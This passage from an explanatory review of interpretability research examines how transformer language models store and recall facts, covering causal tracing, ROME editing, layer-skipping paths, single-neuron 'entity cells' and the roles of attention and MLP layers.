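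Nanda and colleagues ran a cleaner test on facts with no rules of thumb, training small networks to map pairs of integers to random labels. They found these networks no easier to interpret than Pythia. They left the details out of the series because the results were all negative, so readers can't judge how thorough the search was.

### Treating the lookup as a black box

Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the early layers' output as a multi-token embedding, without trying to explain how those layers produce it. A model's ordinary embedding table assigns a vector to each token, and researchers take those vectors as given. Similarly, the early MLP layers assign a vector to "Michael Jordan", from which later layers can read his sport or team. Researchers can study what that vector represents and how later layers use it. The more interesting computation probably happens in those later layers.

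The comparison with a table works only if the early layers don't depend much on the rest of the text. To check this, the researchers removed all but at most nine of the preceding tokens and compared the resulting vectors with the originals. The similarity was high in the first layers but often below 0.95 even at layer 0, and it fell in later layers. Describing the early layers as a multi-token embedding is therefore an approximation. The evidence also comes from a single type of fact, and Nanda and colleagues don't expect the description to cover recall that takes several steps.

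The DeepMind researchers took their failure as evidence against trying to reverse-engineer a whole model, but not against more selective interpretability work. The alignment researcher Lawrence Chan drew a similar conclusion in a comment on the first post. Chan pointed out that models can memorise canary strings, random text that dataset creators insert to detect whether a model trained on their data, and that nobody should expect to find structure there. Chan hoped that no important reasoning depends on the details of such memorisation, so that researchers could recognise the circuits that use facts without understanding how the model stores them.

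About a year later, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and wrote that "this kind of thing is cursed". Nanda admitted to bias but still considered the work on the three-step circuit one of the most trustworthy studies of factual recall. However, Nanda thought that the project had taken too long and that few people had built on it.

### Networks built to store facts

Other researchers have instead designed MLPs that store facts and proved that they work. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), by Nichani, Lee and Bietti, describes a network that takes the sum of a subject vector and a relation vector and returns the right attribute, much like the problem of adding a first name to a surname. The network's size grows in proportion to the number of facts, apart from logarithmic factors.

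Some designs are completely readable. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) starts with one in which every token has its own coordinate. To look up Michael Jordan, the input has a 1 in the coordinate for "Michael" and a −1 in the one for "Jordan". A gate blocks negative values, so only the row of weights for "Michael" stays active. In that row, the column for "Jordan" contains the stored value with its sign reversed, and multiplying by −1 restores it. Every weight is one entry in a table of name pairs. This design needs one coordinate per token, about 50,000 for a typical vocabulary, but Pythia's vectors have 2,560. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes another readable design, with three hidden neurons for every combination of subject and attribute. For 1,500 athletes and three sports,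 that would be 13,500 neurons.

Dugan and colleagues' general version works with compressed vectors. It picks the gate's weights at random and solves a system of linear equations for the others, so that it recalls every stored fact correctly. For some kinds of vectors, its size grows with the number of facts at the slowest rate that information theory allows. No weight belongs to a single fact, because the equations determine the weights together. The procedure as a whole is still easy to explain, which makes it a counterexample to the idea that compressed storage has no explanation, though it is consistent with Google DeepMind's argument that the intermediate values needn't mean anything.

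Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, offer a more intuitive description. In their construction, the network compares its input with every stored key and adds up the stored values, each weighted by how similar its key is to the input. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) calls this a soft lookup, in which the matching key gets a large weight and the others get small ones. The other keys' contributions are interference, and storage fails when they outweigh the right answer.

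Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP can take this form, after an adjustment for correlations between its neurons. This is an algebraic identity that holds whatever the weights are, so it is about as informative about trained models as calling each neuron a list of outputs. It also requires at least as many stored examples as the layer has neurons, so 1,500 athletes would be too few for one of Pythia's layers, which has about 10,000 neurons.

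None of these constructions shows that Pythia or any other pretrained model stores facts in the same way. Garcia and colleagues' best construction needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained MLP to store the same number of facts, so training produces something more efficient. Two networks can also grow at the same rate with the number of facts for different reasons. Dugan and colleagues had to remove a transformer's residual connections and hold part of its attention fixed before it could use these MLPs at all. Garcia and colleagues say that their analysis covers constructed MLPs in one-layer transformers, and they leave pretrained models to future work.

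Training can even put the facts in the embeddings instead of the MLP. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects, each with its own token. Each subject's embedding came to hold the sum of its attributes, and the MLP learned only to select the attribute that matched the relation. When the researchers gave the subjects new embeddings that encoded new facts, the same MLP could retrieve many of those facts without retraining. A name such as Michael Jordan has no embedding of its own, so the earlier layers of a real model would have to build that vector first, a step that Google DeepMind couldn't explain.

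Neurons may be easier to interpret than this one case suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that they could describe a model's computation with as few MLP neurons as features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into interpretable parts. This weakens the case for giving up on neurons altogether, but a short list of the neurons that matter for an athlete's sport would still not explain why those neurons respond to that athlete.

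## Tests of whether a fact has a single location

Google DeepMind couldn't explain how neurons look up a fact, but the fact could still have a definite location. Researchers have looked for such locations by editing facts at different layers, bypassing layers and changing the activity of single neurons. They have also checked whether the results are the same across model families.

### Edits where the trace finds nothing

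Meng and colleagues showed that ROME, their method for writing a fact into one MLP layer, works best on average at the location that causal tracing identifies. But averages can agree even when tracing results and editing success are unrelated for individual facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues compared the two for each of 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly.

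They computed two numbers for each fact at a range of layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns when they restore the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers. The rewrite score is how much an edit raises the probability of the new, false attribute, divided by the largest possible rise. For example, an edit that raises that probability from 2% to 51% scores 49/98, or 0.5.

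If an edit works by overwriting a fact where the model stores it, a fact with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to edit there. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, but the edits still worked.

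Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's rewrite score, and that adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for the tracing effect to explain. But they repeated the analysis with fine-tuning and MEMIT, and with other tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

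This removes one of Meng and colleagues' two reasons for treating ROME's success as evidence about recall. If edits at layer 6 succeed whether or not causal tracing finds the fact there, their success can't show that the fact was there. Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing still shows which internal states carry information about a fact, but that this is a different question from where an edit can change the model's answer.

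Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream. They write that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This resembles Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. Hase and colleagues would find this surprising, though, because arbitrarily rearranging a transformer's layers seriously damages the model, so it should matter where information enters.

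An example in *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) fits the idea of overriding. When GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in", a token associated with South Africa first enters the top ten tokens at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changes the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" already ranks first at layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced the stored fact, the new answer should have appeared at about the same depth as the old one. This is only one fact, but it suggests that the model processes an edited fact differently from one it learned in training.

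Benz and colleagues also found that the traced layer changes with the wording. They gave GPT-2 XL three prompts that it completes with "Paris":

- "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" traced to layer 16.
- "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" traced to layer 12.
- "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" traced to layer 20.

Two of these prompts begin with the same words, "The Eiffel Tower". Each token's state in GPT-2 XL depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the states for those words are the same in both prompts. If both peaks are at the tower's name, the shift from layer 16 to layer 20 must come from how the model uses those states when processing the rest of the prompt, or from chance differences in the noise, rather than from retrieving the fact in a different place.

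The traced location of the fact about the Space Needle's city moved between layers 18 and 14 in the same way. Benz and colleagues describe these as exploratory observations that need proper study, and note that the results tended to fall in a similar region. The examples are therefore stronger evidence against tracing a fact to a single layer than against tracing it to a region.

### How many layers a fact needs

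In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process an entity before the model can answer. They used Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), each with 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model answers correctly with a single token. Their main example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

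The researchers first use an operation called locking to find the layer at which processing of the name can stop. They copy the vectors for "Angela Merkel" at one layer into all the higher layers, so that no later layer can change them. The rest of the prompt runs normally and can still read from those vectors. The path ends at the earliest layer where the model still answers "German" after locking, which is layer 9 in their illustration.

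They then use an operation called isolating to find which earlier layers the model doesn't need. They run the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and save the vectors for his name. Next, they pass Merkel's vectors through only a few chosen layers, feeding the output of each to the next chosen layer. Every other layer up to the end of the path receives Gates's vectors. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers.

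The search starts from the raw token vectors for Merkel's name and skips as many layers as it can at each step. In the illustration, jumping to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but jumping to layer 4 preserves "German". From there, the longest successful jump is to layer 8.

The average path had 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen. One of those steps is the raw token vectors, so Llama needed about five layers and Qwen about seven. The paths ended early, on average at layer 4.61 in Llama and layer 7.97 in Qwen, which agrees with Geva and colleagues' finding that enrichment happens mostly in early layers. The "non-contiguous" in the title describes Qwen better than Llama, since 78.6% of the paths in Qwen skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1% in Llama.

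A layer on the path might combine the tokens of the name, or convert the vector into a form later layers can use, without storing any of the fact. Hochman and colleagues allow for these roles, but still conclude that the model stores each fact across several layers. Their test is more direct evidence that recall takes several steps than that several layers store the fact.

The final state of the name was also often not enough. When they gave the higher layers that state but replaced everything before it with the vectors for the other entity, Llama answered correctly only 55.5% of the time and Qwen 44%. In the remaining cases, later tokens seem to need information from the name at several depths, which makes it harder to pick one layer where the model has "retrieved" the fact.

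They then let the search continue past the layer where the original path ended, and it found a different working path for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer, averaging 9.47 and 10.47 in length, and ended around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of prompts, the start of the original path also worked when joined to the end of the alternative.

The depth of the alternative paths depends partly on the method. In another version of the test, skipped layers received Merkel's most recent vectors instead of those for Gates. The original paths hardly changed, but the alternative ones now ended around layers 18 and 21. The search also probably misses some paths, because it greedily takes the longest jump available instead of trying every combination of layers.

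Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the models use the alternative paths in normal runs. The paths could be unused leftovers from training. The experiment shows that later layers can recall a fact when the researchers force them to, but it doesn't show that the model normally keeps several copies of the fact.

Hochman and colleagues explain Hase's result by arguing that recall requires several transformations of the entity's vector, so an edit could succeed by changing any necessary one, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. They didn't edit any facts to test this. Their explanation also doesn't easily account for late edits, since ROME still scored above 96% at layer 25 of GPT-J's 28. If GPT-J resembles the two newer models, it has usually finished processing the name long before that layer. Hase's suggestion that edits override earlier information seems to fit late edits better.

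### Neurons that respond to one entity

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, including Geva (2026), found single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that strongly affect recall about one person or place. This is surprising because several alternative paths would seem to leave little room for one decisive neuron. The researchers call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" hypothesis in neuroscience, which proposes that a single neuron can represent a complex concept such as a person's grandmother.

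To find a cell for Donald Trump, they use prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump", and record every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They first adjust each activation for how the neuron behaves on 399 generic prompts. Each neuron then gets a score,

score = (average activation)² / standard deviation.

A neuron scores high if it responds strongly to the name and about equally in every prompt. The top-scoring neuron in the network is the candidate cell for that entity. Across 200 well-known entities, 99% of the candidates were in layers 0 to 5, even though the search covered all 28 layers.

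The suppression test multiplies a cell's activation by a factor that falls from 1 to −3. For Barack Obama's cell, neuron 10941 in layer 2, a factor of −3 lowered the score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump fell only to 0.996. For 131 of the 200 cells, suppression substantially reduced recall about the entity without disrupting the model generally.

Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that the cells are necessary for recall. But a factor of −3 makes a neuron write the opposite of its usual output, three times as strongly, instead of just switching it off. The test is therefore better evidence that the cell can block recall than that recall normally depends on it.

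They also tested whether activating a cell can make the model recall facts about an entity without seeing its name. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the vector at X to an average over many entities, and then activated one cell at that position. For 63.3% of the 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, a correct answer was among the five most likely next tokens. This fell to 1.8% with the average vector alone or with another entity's cell.

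This is a large difference for one neuron, but the researchers chose the best of nine activation strengths separately for each entity, which probably raises the 63.3%. The entities are also famous, and the test uses only two questions about each. Other models showed weaker effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, 40 cells passed the suppression test, but only 5 of those passed the activation test. OLMo-7B had the best result outside the Qwen family, with 23 of 37.

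It is also unclear how specific the cells are. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same cell, neuron 10473 in layer 2, and it passes the suppression test for both. Japan shares a cell with the Empire of Japan, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, so these neurons may respond to the word more than to the entity. But Paris keeps the same cell when its name is written in other scripts, and most misspellings of "Barack Obama" lead to the same cell. Some cells therefore respond to more than a particular spelling, but a neuron shared by a city and a football club can't distinguish between the two.

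### Can one cell give access to facts in many layers?

Entity cells are compatible with recall that takes several layers. When the researchers activate Obama's cell in layer 2, the remaining 25 layers still process the result. The cell could signal to those layers that the subject is Obama, and they could supply his spouse or birthplace. Yona and colleagues similarly propose that the cells "gate access to distributed factual circuits". On this reading, the 63.3% figure measures how well one neuron can identify the subject for the rest of the network, and the facts could be anywhere after that neuron.

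The alternative paths are harder to reconcile with a gate that all recall must pass through. Some skip many early layers, so they might bypass the layer that contains the cell. The two studies can't be combined to check this, because Hochman's experiments used Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, where the evidence for entity cells is weaker. A direct test would search for paths in Qwen2.5-7B and check whether they still work without the cell's layer.

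Google DeepMind's result on Michael Jordan is a more direct challenge. If Jordan had an entity cell, ablating it should have damaged all nine facts the researchers tested, whether the cell stored the facts or only identified him. But the effects of ablating neurons barely correlated between facts. A weak correlation could still hide a single unusual neuron, but the researchers also saw no apparent relationship in the scatter plots.

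Both results could be right. DeepMind studied Pythia-2.8b, and Yona and colleagues found that the effects vary a lot between model families. DeepMind also tested only layers 2 to 6, while many of the cells in Qwen are in layers 0 and 1. It replaced each neuron's output with an average, which is a milder change than reversing it. Jordan isn't among the 200 entities in Yona's study, so nobody has compared the methods on the same person. For now, the Jordan result is good evidence against assuming that every well-known entity has such a cell in every model.

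### Attention and MLP layers in Qwen

In Qwen models, Choe and colleagues found that early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers to the attributes at the last subject token. This seems to conflict with entity cells, which are MLP neurons in the same model family, but Choe and colleagues' evidence is more mixed than that finding suggests.

When they added noise and then restored clean states in Qwen2.5-1.5B, restoring early attention had a notably large effect. They then repeated Meng's severing test separately on the attention and MLP layers where the effect was most concentrated. Severing attention reduced the effect of restoration by only 8.25%, while severing MLP layers reduced it by 83.55%. In GPT-2 XL, severing attention reduced the effect by 31.32%, even though GPT-2 XL is supposed to rely on attention less.

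Choe and colleagues think that severing attention underestimates its role, because information can reach the token by other routes. Alternatively, severing attention may have little effect because the restored state already contains what early attention has collected, while the MLP layers still have to turn it into attributes. Choe and colleagues' appendix describes the Qwen family as using both attention and MLP layers, which fits this second explanation better than it fits a simple ranking of the two.

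They couldn't explain why Qwen differs. Attention might matter more in Qwen because it has to combine the tokens of a name, but the pattern persisted in 100 prompts with single-token subjects. Attention can still contribute in those prompts, because a token can also attend to itself and to words before the name. MLP layer size, number of attention heads, attention type and vocabulary size didn't explain the difference either.

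Entity cells could fit this picture if early attention supplies the information that activates them. A neuron's input vector already includes attention's output, so blocking attention might stop a cell from responding to the name. Neither study tested this, but researchers could do so by blocking early attention in Qwen2.5-7B and measuring whether the cells still respond.

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found a similar division of labour in another type of model. A masked diffusion language model fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides of them. The researchers hid the subject, then restored parts of the computation at its position in a model called LLaDA-8B. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, they found:

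| Restored part | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.238 |
| MLP layers 1 to 8 | 0.781 |
| Both | 0.943 |

Only the combination came close to full recovery. When Guo and colleagues tested one layer at a time, attention in layer 0 had a large effect, while no single MLP layer had an effect above about 0.03. Testing single layers would therefore make attention look dominant, even though the MLP layers have a larger effect as a group. A similar effect could explain part of Choe and colleagues' restoration result, but not their knockout result, because there they blocked five layers at a time and early attention still mattered more.

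These results don't prove that the MLP layers depend on attention. The separate effects add up to slightly more than the combined effect, so they overlap. This is expected because the restored MLP outputs come from a clean run and already reflect what attention supplied in that run.

Guo and colleagues found the same general pattern in Dream-7B, another diffusion model, with strong attention effects at the subject in layers 0 to 5. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dream 7B* that they started the model's training from the weights of Qwen2.5, so Dream could have inherited its reliance on early attention from Qwen. But LLaDA was trained from scratch and also relies on attention in layer 0, so inheritance from Qwen can't be the whole explanation.

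The comparison is limited because the subject's tokens in LLaDA mostly use attention to read the words that state the relation. Letting them read only those words preserved 84% of the effect of layer-0 attention. A left-to-right model can't do this for "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the relation comes after the name, although it could for "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". If Qwen uses attention and MLP layers in sequence, its attention must often collect something else, such as the earlier parts of the name. Restoring early attention and early MLP layers in Qwen2.5, first separately and then together, would test whether it uses them in sequence.
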